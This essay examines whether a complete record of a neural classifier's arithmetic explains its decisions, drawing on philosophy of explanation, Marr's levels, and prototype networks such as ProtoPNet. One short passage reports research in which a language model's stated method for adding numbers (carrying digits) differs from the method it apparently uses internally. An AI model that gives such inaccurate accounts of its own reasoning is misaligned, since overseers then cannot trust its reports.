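# Does a record of a neural classifier's calculations explain its decisions?

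## What a classifier computes and what a trace records

A neural classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs into species or scans into healthy and diseased. It does this by arithmetic, and a training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the constants. The procedure adjusts them over many labelled examples until the program's answers mostly match the labels. Because the whole decision is arithmetic, an engineer can record every step of it for any input, but may not know what many of the recorded numbers measure. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such a record explains the decision.

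### How a photograph becomes a point

A classifier receives a small colour photograph as roughly 150,000 numbers, three for each pixel. A part of the network called the encoder turns them into a much shorter list of numbers, and the final decision depends only on that list. The numbers in the list can serve as coordinates, just as two numbers locate a point on graph paper and three locate a point in a room. Real encoders often produce hundreds of numbers or more, so the point lies in a space with too many dimensions to draw, but the ordinary formula for distance still works there. This is the representation space, which engineers often call latent space.

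Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparing images, since thousands of them change when a bird moves slightly to the left. Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, estimated that one object can produce at least 100 million distinguishable images: more than a thousand positions in view, times more than a thousand rotations in depth, times ten or more rotations in the plane of the picture, times ten or more sizes. A program that recognized one person's face by measuring distances between raw images might need about that many examples. With a representation that stays the same whatever the pose, it would need one, provided that different faces lie further apart than the noise in the data. Poggio was writing about the brain's visual system and his figures are only orders of magnitude, but they illustrate how much a good encoder can reduce the number of examples needed.

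A feature is a property of inputs that the network has learned to detect and use in its calculations. A bird classifier might use red plumage, a crest or, undesirably, the kind of foliage behind the bird. Engineers do not choose the features, and training does not label them. A feature is opaque when people can read its numerical values but do not know what it means. Gyges similarly argues in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that the people who build networks understand the mathematics, the training method and the objective, because they had to write these down, but mostly do not know what training put into the network.

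Once inputs are points, the last step of classification can be simple. The designer stores some labelled inputs, called reference examples, and runs them through the encoder. Under the nearest-neighbour rule, a new input goes through the same encoder and takes the label of the closest reference example. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) counts classifiers of this kind as transparent on the ground that their procedure is clear. In a common variant, several of the nearest examples vote on the label. In another, used in prototype networks, the stored points are prototypes, whose positions in representation space are learned in training. Each prototype stands for a typical example or part of a class.

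### A cardinal, worked through

Suppose that someone photographs a red bird and the encoder maps the photograph to the point (3, 4). The classifier has three reference examples, two cardinals and a tanager. (The scarlet tanager is also a red bird, with black wings and no crest.)

| Reference example | Coordinates | Distance from (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| First cardinal | (3, 3) | √(0² + 1²) = 1 |
| Second cardinal | (1, 4) | √(2² + 0²) = 2 |
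| Tanager | (6, 8) | √(3² + 4²) = 5 |

The nearest example, at a distance of 1, is a cardinal, so the answer is "cardinal". A vote among all three examples would give the same answer by two to one. A single cardinal prototype midway between the two cardinals, at (2, 3.5), would also give that answer. It would be about 1.1 from the new photograph, although no stored photograph is at that point.

A working system would have far more than two coordinates and three examples, but this small case is enough to show the difficulty, which does not depend on scale. Anyone can check the table without learning from it what the 3 or the 4 measures.

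### The full trace and the comparison account

A full trace is the complete record of every calculation the network performs on one input, from input values to output. For the bird it contains:

- the pixel values of the photograph;
- every multiplication, addition and other operation in the encoder, layer by layer, with the weights (the constants that training has set) and all the intermediate results;
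- the resulting coordinates, (3, 4);
- the coordinates of the three reference examples, and the subtractions, squares and square roots that give 1, 2 and 5;
- the comparison of the three distances, the choice of the smallest, and the label that goes with it.

Most of the record belongs to the encoder, and most of that is routine arithmetic. Suppose that the encoder's last layer receives the numbers 2, 0 and 5 from the layer before. It computes the first coordinate by multiplying them by the weights 0.5, 1 and 0.4 and adding the products, which gives 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. For the second coordinate, the weights are 1, −2 and 0.4, which gives 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. A real trace consists of an enormous number of such lines. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular network for classifying images, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten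 billion operations to classify one picture. Checking those operations at one per second, without sleep, would take a person more than 300 years.

A comparison account is a partial record that gives only the input's distances from the reference examples or prototypes and how those distances determine the class. For the bird, the whole account is that the photograph is at distance 1 from one cardinal, 2 from another and 5 from a tanager, and that the classifier assigns the class of the nearest example. Designers usually show the reference photographs too, so that users can judge the comparison by eye.

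This account leaves out the pixels, the encoder's computation and the coordinates. Moving all four points ten units to the right would not change any of its numbers. The account would also be the same if another encoder had produced the same distances from different features, and critics of such accounts have based an argument on this possibility.

The bird classifier decides by comparison, but not every classifier whose decisions people explain with nearby examples works this way. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a looser practice in which engineers train a network for some task, find the stored examples nearest to a new input in the network's learned space, and report them with the prediction. These distances may be accurate and still play no part in producing the prediction.

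People often use "reasoning trace" to mean the chain of reasoning that many language models write out before or after an answer. That text is part of the network's output, whereas a full trace records the arithmetic that produces the output. The text can describe a different method from the one the network used. Gyges gives the example of a language model that adds two whole numbers. Researchers who looked inside such models found that they appear to turn the numbers into positions on a circle or helix and add them by rotation. When asked how it got the sum, the model describes carrying digits, as schools teach.

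A trace also differs from the program's code, which specifies what should happen on any input, because it records what did happen on one. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, a philosophical analysis from 2020, Creel uses the term "run transparency" for knowledge of a program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual hardware and data. Her examples include telescopes hung from balloons in the upper atmosphere, where cosmic rays can flip single bits in the electronics and corrupt the measurements. Nobody would find that fault by reading the code, but a complete enough record of the run would contain the wrong number.

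### Three different questions

Someone who asks why the classifier gave the label "cardinal" may be asking how it calculated that label, what the coordinates stand for, or why training produced those coordinates and not others.

The full trace shows exactly how the classifier calculated its answer, and readers can check every number. The encoder produced (3, 4), the distances were 1, 2 and 5, and the rule selected the smallest.

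Further arithmetic on the same photograph does not obviously show what the coordinates stand for. The first coordinate might rise with the redness of the plumage, or with the amount of snow in the picture if the cardinals in the training set were photographed in snowy gardens. This particular trace could be the same, line for line, in either case. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to look beyond the single run, for instance by giving the classifier pictures of red birds without snow and of snow without red birds.

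Why training produced these coordinates depends on which photographs the network saw, what objective it was trained on, and where its weights started. A trace of one decision includes the finished weights but no record of how training produced them. People can make progress on this question while knowing very little about the inside of a network. For example, *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, a language model trained mainly to predict the next word or part of a word, counted the letters in a list with 97% accuracy when the right answer was 30 and 17% accuracy when it was 29. The likely reason is that "30" appears more often in ordinary text. This explanation relies on the training objective and does not use a trace.

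Lipton's three notions of transparency correspond fairly well to these questions. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, which rules out models with anonymous features. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure, for example well enough to prove that it will converge to a single solution. The bird classifier's last step is easily simulatable, but it is not decomposable as long as nobody knows what the coordinates mean.

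*Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* also uses the phrase "algorithmic transparency", but to mean an understanding of the procedure a model uses to generate its output. It calls nearest-neighbour classifiers transparent in this sense. Two writers can therefore agree or disagree about whether such a classifier is transparent without having the same property in mind.

### Processing and representation

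Gilpin and colleagues divide explanations of deep networks into explanations of processing and explanations of representation, a distinction close to the one between calculation and meaning. The first kind answers the question "Why does this particular input lead to that particular output?", and the second describes what information the network contains. Gilpin and colleagues compare explaining processing to explaining a program's execution trace (the step-by-step log of one run), and explaining representation to explaining the program's internal data structures.

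In this comparison, the trace is the thing that needs explaining, and a researcher produces the explanation. Because the trace may run to ten billion operations, Gilpin and colleagues take the basic problem to be how to reduce that complexity. One method is to build a simpler model that behaves like the network, and another is to highlight the small part of the computation that matters most. Elsewhere in the paper, they allow that revealing all the operations and parameters gives a perfectly complete explanation, so a full trace can count as one. But they treat completeness and intelligibility to people as separate virtues that are hard to achieve together.

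Representation looks easier to study than processing, at least in theory, because it has fewer parts. ResNet's billions of operations fall into about 100 layers, and each layer outputs between 64 and 2,048 channels per pixel. Researchers can study a whole layer, a single unit, or a direction in representation space that combines many units. For the bird, explaining the processing means showing how the network gets from this photograph to "cardinal", while explaining the representation means finding out what varies in the world, or in the photographs, when the first coordinate goes from 3 to 6.

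### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr set out an older scheme in his book *Vision* (1982). He held that nobody completely understands an information-processing device until they understand it at three levels, and he used a supermarket cash register as an example. The computational level covers what the machine does and why that is the right thing to do. The register adds, because the rules that shoppers expect at a till (buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference) define addition. The level of representation and algorithm covers how it adds, which might be by using Arabic numerals and carrying digits. The level of implementation covers the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm by different physical means.

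The bird classifier looks like this:

- **Computational level:** it assigns species names to photographs, because its users want to know which bird they have seen.
- **Representation and algorithm:** it represents each photograph by two numbers and returns the label of the nearest reference example.
- **Implementation:** a particular processor holds the weights in memory and carries out the multiplications.

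The middle line is less informative than it looks. Davies and Khakzar (2024) argue in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that, without further interpretation, Marr's levels apply only trivially to a trained network. One can call the lists of numbers the representations and the run from input to output the algorithm, but that leaves open which properties the numbers represent and what procedure the run carries out. Marr's own definition supports this argument. He defines a representation as a formal system that makes certain information explicit, together with a specification of how it does so. The numeral 37 makes explicit how many tens and units a number contains, and the rules of Arabic notation specify how. XXXVII represents the same number under different rules. The engineers have the numbers (3, 4) but not the rules that specify what they represent.

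It is unclear which level a full trace belongs to. Ku and colleagues put artificial neurons and circuits at the implementation level, alongside the brain's cells and circuits, and a record of individual multiplications seems to belong there too. But the nearest-neighbour rule at the end of the same trace seems more like an algorithm. Marr thought the computational level mattered most, and he compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. He also accepted that some phenomena need explaining at only one or two of the levels.

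None of Marr's levels covers training. Poggio, who had worked out the original scheme with Marr, proposed in 2012 to add learning as a level above computation, and evolution above learning. A colleague, Keith Nishihara, suggested instead that learning has its own computational theory, algorithms and mechanisms. Under either proposal, explaining how a system came to have its representations is different from explaining what it does with them.

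A user asks why the classifier called the bird a cardinal, and an engineer hands over a complete and correct trace. Nobody, including the engineer, knows what the two coordinates stand for. The dispute is over whether the user now has an explanation of the decision.

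## The view that the calculation is the explanation

One view is that the engineer has already explained the decision, because the trace contains every step by which the classifier reached its label. On this view, a user who cannot follow the trace still has an explanation, though a difficult one.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) defend this view in detail in *What is Interpretability?*. They write about medical AI, where many people believe that more accurate systems are less explainable because accuracy requires complexity. Erasmus and colleagues reply that philosophers of science have spent nearly a century working out what an explanation is, and that neural networks fit four of the best-known accounts.

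Their test case is a classifier that uses mammograms to grade the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer. Researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained it on 41,479 images. It has 18 layers and sorts tissue into four categories, from fatty to dense. It agreed with expert assessments 77% of the time in testing and 90% of the time later in a clinic.

### Four accounts of explanation

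Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published the *deductive-nomological* account of explanation in 1948 ("nomological" means roughly "lawful"). They held that an explanation is a deductive argument whose conclusion describes the thing to be explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* lists their conditions. The conclusion must follow logically from the premises, the premises must be true, and at least one premise must be a law of nature that the argument needs. For example, an astronomer can deduce Mars's future position from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities.

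Erasmus and colleagues derive a mammogram's classification by arithmetic from the input values, the network's architecture, all its weights, and the rule that an image goes to the most probable class. They also list the output value as a premise, but the argument does not need it, since the weights and the inputs already fix it. The label "cardinal" follows in the same way from the pixels, the encoder's weights, the coordinates of the three reference examples and the nearest-neighbour rule.

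Hempel thought that such arguments explain an event because they show that it was to be expected. The trace meets that standard very well, because anyone with the weights and the photograph could have worked out the label in advance with certainty. Scientists in most fields cannot predict single events with certainty.

Hempel's *inductive-statistical* account covers events that a law makes probable but not certain. The encyclopedia article *Explanation* gives his example of John Jones, who recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection after taking penicillin. If the probability of a quick recovery is 0.9 with the drug and 0.1 without it, the treatment makes the recovery highly probable and so explains it. Hempel also required the explanation to use all relevant knowledge. If the doctors know that Jones's strain resists penicillin, they can no longer use 0.9.

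Erasmus and colleagues use this account to explain the network's accuracy rather than any single classification. The training procedure serves as the statistical law, the training images supply the particular facts, and together they make it probable that the network will agree with the experts. This explanation requires information from outside the trace. It would also depend on what the hospital knows. For example, if an image came from a type of scanner missing from the training data, the general accuracy figure would not help much.

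According to Wesley Salmon's 1984 *causal-mechanical* account, explaining an event means showing how it fits into the causal structure of the world. Causal processes carry a structure through space and time, as sound waves do in air, and causal interactions occur when processes meet and change one another. Noise-cancelling headphones, for example, work by producing an inverted copy of a sound wave, which interferes with the original. In the mammogram classifier, Erasmus and colleagues count the input of the image and the operations of each layer as processes, and the signals between artificial neurons as interactions.

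The *new mechanist* account dates from around 2000. Its supporters explain a phenomenon by identifying the entities and activities that regularly bring it about, from the starting conditions to the end, without gaps. A biologist explaining protein synthesis names entities such as ribosomes and messenger RNA, and activities such as binding. For the classifier, the entities are artificial neurons and layers, and the activity is signalling. The input and the configuration of the network are the starting conditions, and the process ends with the output. One could go down another level, to the circuits of the chip, but Erasmus and colleagues see no need. Each science has a level that it treats as unproblematic, and they stop at the artificial neurons unless something suggests that the classification depends on the hardware. (A flipped bit of the kind that Creel describes would be a reason to go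 lower.)

### Complexity and understanding

None of the conditions these accounts set on an explanation concerns its size. If someone replaces one law in a deduction with fifty laws that jointly entail it, the conclusion still follows, and a mechanism with a million more parts is still a mechanism. Erasmus and colleagues call this the indefeasibility of explanation, meaning that adding complexity to the explanation of a phenomenon does not entail that the phenomenon is any less explainable. They accept that the added complexity may make the explanation worse.

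The thesis is weakest for statistical explanations. New facts can lower the probability of the outcome, and Erasmus and colleagues say that the explanation then becomes less successful but remains an explanation of the same kind. Hempel, by contrast, would have denied that the penicillin explained Jones's recovery if the probability of recovery had been below one half. This disagreement matters little for the bird example, because the outcome can be deduced from the trace.

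Erasmus and colleagues argue that complexity damages understanding rather than explanation. To understand something, a person must have an explanation of it and grasp that explanation, which depends partly on who the person is. An engineer may understand an account of the network that a radiologist does not. So although understanding requires an explanation, it does not follow that an explanation must be understood to count as one. For example, a student can have a correct proof, copied from the board, before being able to follow it.

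On this view, much of what researchers call explaining a network is *interpretation*, which means turning one explanation into another that somebody finds easier to understand. The view's defenders give an example with an opaque feature. Suppose an explanation of how a network classifies breast tissue mentions a variable *v*, and the reader does not know what *v* means. Investigation shows that *v* is radiologically white tissue. Replacing *v* with those words gives a new explanation that is easier to understand, but the version with *v* was already an explanation. By the same reasoning, "the photograph is at (3, 4) and the nearest example is at (3, 3)" already explains the label, and finding out what the 3 measures would be interpretation.

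This is the step critics are most likely to reject. If it takes an investigation to find out what *v* is, the second explanation contains a fact about mammograms that nobody could get by rewording the first. Erasmus and colleagues can reply that this fact answers a different question, what *v* stands for, which the first explanation was never meant to settle.

Erasmus and colleagues do not rely on the view, held by some philosophers, that an explanation is the mechanism itself rather than a description of it. That view would be the easiest way to make their case, because every network would then come with its own explanation, whether or not anybody recorded its calculations. But they think it is irrelevant to people who ask for explainable AI, because those people want an account that someone can give them. So the explanation is the record of the calculation rather than the calculation itself.

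### Knowing a machine because people built it

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, defend a similar conclusion in much sharper terms. They object to extending "mysterianism", the idea that people cannot understand the human mind, to machines. They argue that because people designed and built neural networks, they know the networks' mechanistic structure, what the networks are for, and which mathematical function each one is meant to approximate. Nobody can fully predict what a pendulum or a database will do either, but experts still understand how such systems compute. They conclude that people who say nobody understands neural networks are not using "understanding" as a technical term. They think the word serves to sell AI by making it seem mysterious.

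According to a sentence from the preprint, quoted by a contributor to the Nexa mailing list, what has changed is the amount of data, which grew from nine thousand data points in 1988 to 14 million in the ImageNet collection in 2018 and nearly everything on the internet by 2025. If that is right, a large modern network is no more mysterious in kind than a small old one.

The argument from design is incomplete, however, because nobody designs the weights. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), researchers would have no idea how to choose good values in advance. The builders know the function they trained the network to approximate, which may not be the function it computes. A bird classifier that has learned to detect snow was trained toward the same target function as one that has learned to detect red plumage. A defender of the trace can partly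 answer this objection, because the finished weights can be read and, together with the architecture, they determine exactly which function the network computes, whatever its builders intended.

Robin K. Hill, in a 2023 column for Communications of the ACM, calls deep learning a "white box" and questions what people want when they ask for more. People are puzzled that the units in a dog classifier do not seem to match the features they would mention themselves, such as a wet nose, ears and fur. Hill asks why the units should match, since people may not know which features they use and may really go by the gait or the tilt of the head. Similarly, past societies explained personality by blood, bile and phlegm, and nobody would expect to find those in a network.

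Hill's argument supports the trace in a way that the others do not. If a coordinate has no equivalent in human vocabulary, an engineer who doesn't supply one has left nothing out. But Hill goes too far in calling the search for meaningful units misguided. Researchers who studied AlphaZero, a chess program that taught itself to play, found that the quantities it computes often correspond to human chess concepts, such as whether the opponent can capture the queen. Researchers therefore have to check case by case whether a feature has a human name.

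### A network small enough to check

So far the argument has been that a trace meets various definitions. A small network shows what someone can do with one. It has two rectified linear units, which are among the commonest parts of modern networks. Such a unit passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise returns zero, which mathematicians write as max(0, *z*). The network computes

f = 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₂ − 1).

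Let the label be "cardinal" if f is above zero and "tanager" otherwise. Nothing that follows depends on what x₁ and x₂ measure, so they can be as opaque as the bird's coordinates. For the input (3, 1.5), the trace runs like this:

- the first unit receives 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and passes it on;
- the second unit receives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and passes it on;
- the output is 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5, so the label is "cardinal".

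Both units are active, meaning that both received positive numbers. While that is true, each "max" has no effect and can be removed, leaving 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₂ − 1), which simplifies to 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1. This formula gives the network's exact output for every input at which both units are active, that is, wherever x₁ is greater than x₂ and x₂ is greater than 1.

The formula supports counterfactuals, which are statements about what the classifier would have decided if the input had been different. If x₂ had been 1.7, the output would have been 6 − 5.1 + 1 = 1.9, and the label would still have been "cardinal". The label changes when x₂ reaches 7/3 (about 2.33) with x₁ held at 3, or when x₁ falls to 1.75 with x₂ held at 1.5. An engineer can work all this out from one full trace, because it includes the weights. A log of only the results (1.5, 0.5, 2.5) would not be enough.

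Further away, the formula fails. At (3, 0.5) it gives 5.5, but the second unit has switched off and the true output is 5. Other formulas apply there, and the weights supply those too:

| Active units | Where | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > 1 | 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 |
| First only | x₁ > x₂ and x₂ ≤ 1 | 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| Second only | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ > 1 | 1 − x₂ |
| Neither | x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 |

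Erasmus and colleagues discuss a simpler case, a network that has learned to return the absolute value of its input, so that both 1 and −1 give 1. The rule "the output equals the input" is exactly right for positive inputs, and they call an explanation restricted like this *local*. In their terms, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 is a local interpretation of the larger network. They do not think an explanation has to support counterfactuals. The philosopher James Woodward does, but a trace that includes the weights partly meets even his requirement.

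The method works on networks of any size built from such units, but the results become unwieldy. A local formula for the bird photograph would have about 150,000 coefficients for each coordinate of the encoder's output. A network with 100 units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ (more than 10³⁰) patterns of activity, although many may never occur. Erasmus and colleagues would call this a loss of understanding, but the formula would still be exact.

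### Hexed salt

Philosophers have known for decades that a valid derivation can fail to explain. Henry Kyburg and Salmon used the example of a teaspoon of salt. Somebody hexed the salt by making hand gestures over it, then put it in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water. Therefore the salt dissolved. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the hexing had nothing to do with why the salt dissolved. The argument's logical form does not reveal this problem, and the conclusion would not follow without the premise about the hexing.

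A trace could have the same fault, since some of its ten billion operations may be as irrelevant to the decision as the hex is to the salt's dissolving. *Explanation* records two repairs that keep Hempel's account mostly intact. One is to deny that the statement about hexed salt is a law, and the other is to require the most general law available, which would be that all salt dissolves. Salmon went further and denied that explanations are arguments. He held that whatever an explanation cites must be relevant to the outcome in the world, at first statistically and later causally.

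Erasmus and colleagues are less strict. They hold that an irrelevant premise makes an explanation much worse, but that only a false premise, such as "all and only hexed salt dissolves", stops it from being an explanation. They add that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in this way.

That last claim is too strong, because some steps in a trace don't affect the output, and others affect the output but not the decision the user asked about. In the small network at (3, 0.5), the second unit receives −0.5 and outputs zero, so its outgoing weight could be −1 or −100 without changing the result. At (3, 1.5) the unit is active, but removing it would raise the output from 2.5 to 3 without changing the label.

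Defenders can reply better with Salmon's idea of relevance, because relevance is unusually easy to test in a network. An engineer can change any step, recalculate everything after it, and see whether the label changes. The weights and the trace are therefore enough to find the steps that make no difference, whereas the argument about the salt doesn't show that the hexing makes no difference.

Salmon's approach also deals with the best-known objection to Hempel. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the flagpole's height and the position of the sun, and this explains the shadow. One can also deduce the height from the shadow and the sun's position, but the shadow does not explain the height. Similarly, one can deduce that x₂ is 1.5 in the small network if x₁ is 3 and the output is 2.5, but the output does not explain the input. A trace rules out the backward explanation because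 it records which calculation came first. The case for the trace is therefore stronger if it rests on the causal accounts than on deduction alone.

### Whether weights state a law

Hempel's account also requires an explanation to include a law, and a list of weights may not contain one. He distinguished laws from generalizations that merely happen to be true. The law "All gases expand when heated under constant pressure" can help explain why a particular sample of gas expanded, but "All members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald," even if true, cannot explain why a particular member is bald.

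Although a single weight, such as 0.4, entails nothing general, the weights and architecture together entail what the network returns for every input, including inputs nobody has tried. A different person on the school board might have had hair, but a network with the weights of the small example must return 1.9 at (3, 1.7), unless the hardware fails. In this respect, the generalization about the network is like the law about gases.

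The generalization given by a network's weights, however, covers only that network and holds only until someone retrains it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that biology and economics also rely on generalizations that have exceptions or a narrow scope, such as Mendel's law of segregation. Woodward thinks that these are not laws but can still explain, while Sandra Mitchell thinks that they are laws. A defender of the trace can accept either view. If Mitchell is right, the weights may well express a law, and if Woodward is right, explanations do not need laws. No account of what makes something a law is generally accepted, so it is hard to settle whether the narrow scope of the weights is a serious objection.

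A generalization about a network also differs from the generalization about birds that the network relies on. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a model may predict accurately because it relies on a real causal structure, a stable correlation that nobody has explained, or an accident in its training data. "Birds photographed in snow are cardinals" would be such an accident, like the bald school board. A network that relied on it would still compute its outputs with complete regularity. The trace could then explain why the network gave its answer even though there was no good reason for that answer.

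### The level in the middle

In a June 2026 reply to Guest and colleagues on the blog kripken, Zakai agrees that there is nothing mystical about neural networks and that people know a great deal about them. In terms of Marr's levels, people know what a network is for (the top level) and its arithmetic (the bottom level), but they mostly do not know the algorithm in between.

Zakai illustrates the point with an ordinary chess program written by hand. Someone who has bet money on beating it would benefit from knowing that it looks only three moves ahead, because it will then miss any threat that takes four. It would also help to know that the program plays only from memorized positions, if it does, because a few odd moves will then lead to a position it has not stored. Even a player who had the source code would search it for facts of this kind. Knowing that the program plays chess would not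 help, and neither would sitting at the computer it runs on.

Zakai quotes Guest and colleagues asking why understanding one unit should not amount to understanding hundreds or thousands, and answers that units can do things together that none of them can do alone. The absolute-value network is a small example. A single rectified linear unit cannot compute an absolute value, because its output can only rise or only fall as its input increases, but two units can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Large enough networks can approximate practically any function, so knowing how each unit works leaves open an immense range of things that the whole network might be doing. Guest and colleagues would say that the remaining unknown is the data the network stores in compressed form. Zakai replies that compression needs an algorithm too.

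Many researchers who study the inside of networks make the same assumption as Zakai. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes staff at the AI company Anthropic making much the same point in 2023. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) borrows a definition from the new mechanists, on which a mechanism performs a function by virtue of its parts, their operations and their organization. But it treats a network's mechanisms as things researchers have yet to uncover. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) proposes five principles for inferring mechanisms from evidence, and distinguishes what a component represents from what later components pick up from it. If a list of units and signals were the mechanism researchers were looking for, they would have little left to infer.

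Erasmus and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that there may be higher-level mechanistic explanations, in terms of more intuitive activities of particular layers or units, which people might understand more easily. But they argue that the lower-level account would still be an explanation. Defenders can add that Zakai's examples concern how a program plays in general, whereas the user asked about one photograph. Zakai accepts Guest and colleagues' use of "understanding" but thinks scientists have other valid uses for the word.

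Some of the disagreement is therefore about words, but the two kinds of knowledge also let people answer different questions. An engineer who has the weights can calculate the label the classifier would give any altered photograph, provided that someone supplies the new pixels. A user who asks whether the bird would still have been labelled a cardinal without the snow has not supplied them. Someone must first edit out the snow, which can be done in countless ways, and testing a few of them does not show that the rest would get the same label. Someone who knew that the classifier relied on plumage and ignored the background could answer without editing anything.

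## The view that comparisons with examples explain a decision

People can't follow ten billion operations, but they can judge whether the birds in two photographs look alike. Some computer scientists therefore design classifiers that decide by comparing each input with examples, and they offer the comparisons as the explanation. If the classifier chose "cardinal" because the new photograph's coordinates are close to those of a stored photograph of a cardinal, the user can compare the two photographs without knowing what any coordinate measures.

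### Prototypes for handwritten digits

In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) built a network of this kind to read handwritten digits. They wrote that its explanations are "loyal to what the network actually computes". Researchers now usually call such an explanation faithful, meaning that it matches the calculation inside the network and not only the answer. Li and colleagues argued against the common practice of training a network first and fitting an explanation to it afterwards. They warned that this practice may make it easy to produce several convincing explanations of the same classification that contradict one another and are all wrong.

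The encoder reduces each image from 784 pixel values to 40 numbers, and the network stores 15 prototypes as points in that 40-dimensional space. For a new image, the network computes the squared distance to each prototype, uses learned weights to combine the distances into a score for each digit, and turns the scores into probabilities. All 15 distances can therefore affect every score. If there were one prototype per digit, and each digit's score were minus the distance to its prototype, the network would simply choose the digit with the nearest prototype.

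Training reduces four quantities at once. The first is the labelling error, and the second is the error made by a decoder, an extra part of the network that turns the 40 numbers back into an image. The other two are the distance from each prototype to its nearest training image and the distance from each training image to its nearest prototype. After training, researchers can feed a prototype into the decoder and look at the digit it produces. The network labelled 99.22% of test images correctly, against 99.24% and 99.23% for two similar networks without a prototype layer, so the comparisons barely reduced accuracy on this fairly easy task.

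### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

The decoder failed to produce realistic prototypes when the images were ordinary photographs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) removed the decoder in *This Looks Like That* and compared parts of images rather than whole ones. They tested their network, ProtoPNet, on photographs of 200 bird species.

1. **Encoder.** A standard image network with two added layers turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches. Each patch is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers (the designers choose which) and corresponds to a region of the picture.
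2. **Distances.** The network has ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all, and each is a list of the same length as a patch. The network computes the squared distance from every prototype to every patch, which makes 98,000 distances.
3. **Similarities.** It converts each squared distance d² into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero.
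4. **Maximum.** For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. This number measures how strongly the prototype's part is present somewhere in the picture.
5. **Class scores.** It multiplies the 2,000 remaining scores by weights and adds them up separately for each species. A final step turns these totals into probabilities.

With natural logarithms and ε set to 0.0001, the third step gives scores like these:

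| Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 9 | 0.11 |

The score drops steeply as the distance increases from zero, so a close match contributes a lot. Ten prototypes at a squared distance of 1 would contribute less in total than one exact match.

In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. If these were the only two prototypes and the weights had not changed, the totals would be 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 for the clay-colored sparrow and 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53 for the Brewer's sparrow. The final step would turn these into probabilities of about 98% and 2%.

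ProtoPNet shows the user pictures as well as scores. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, it draws a box around the bird's head and shows it next to a training photograph of another woodpecker's head, with a similarity score of 6.499. It does the same for the wing, with a score of 4.392. To place each box, the software enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of scores to the size of the photograph and encloses the highest-scoring region.

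Engineers can illustrate prototypes with photographs because of a training step that Chen and colleagues call projection. Training begins by adjusting the encoder and the prototypes together. Besides penalizing wrong labels, it pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species and pushes all the patches away from prototypes of other species. After this stage, a prototype may not coincide with any patch, like the cardinal prototype at (2, 3.5) in the earlier example. Projection moves each prototype to the nearest patch from any training photograph of its own species, so the cardinal prototype would move to the position of one of the two stored cardinals. Each prototype then has the same coordinates as a patch of a real photograph, which engineers can show users. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, small moves of this kind do not change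 correct predictions that the network made with enough confidence.

The last stage of training adjusts the weights on the similarity scores, with a penalty that pushes negative weights towards zero. This makes the network rely less on arguments of the form "it is a cardinal because it does not look like a tanager".

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version's accuracy with the original's on cropped photographs. The two versions built on VGG networks were more accurate than the originals (78.0% against 75.1% in one case), and the other four were less accurate, by at most 3.5 percentage points. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised the accuracy to 84.8%, though a user would have three times as many prototypes to look at.

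*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of networks of this type, lists three reasons researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable. ProtoPNet's last layer is a simple linear model, its decision rests only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful and representative parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but whether the prototypes are meaningful depends on what the encoder has learned.

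### Rudin's case against explaining afterwards

Cynthia Rudin worked on both networks and made the general case for designing models this way. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to explaining one model with a second, usually simpler model that imitates it. If the second model imitated the first perfectly, nobody would need the first, so the second must be wrong somewhere. If the two agree 90% of the time, the second is wrong about a tenth of cases, and Rudin concludes that people can trust neither model.

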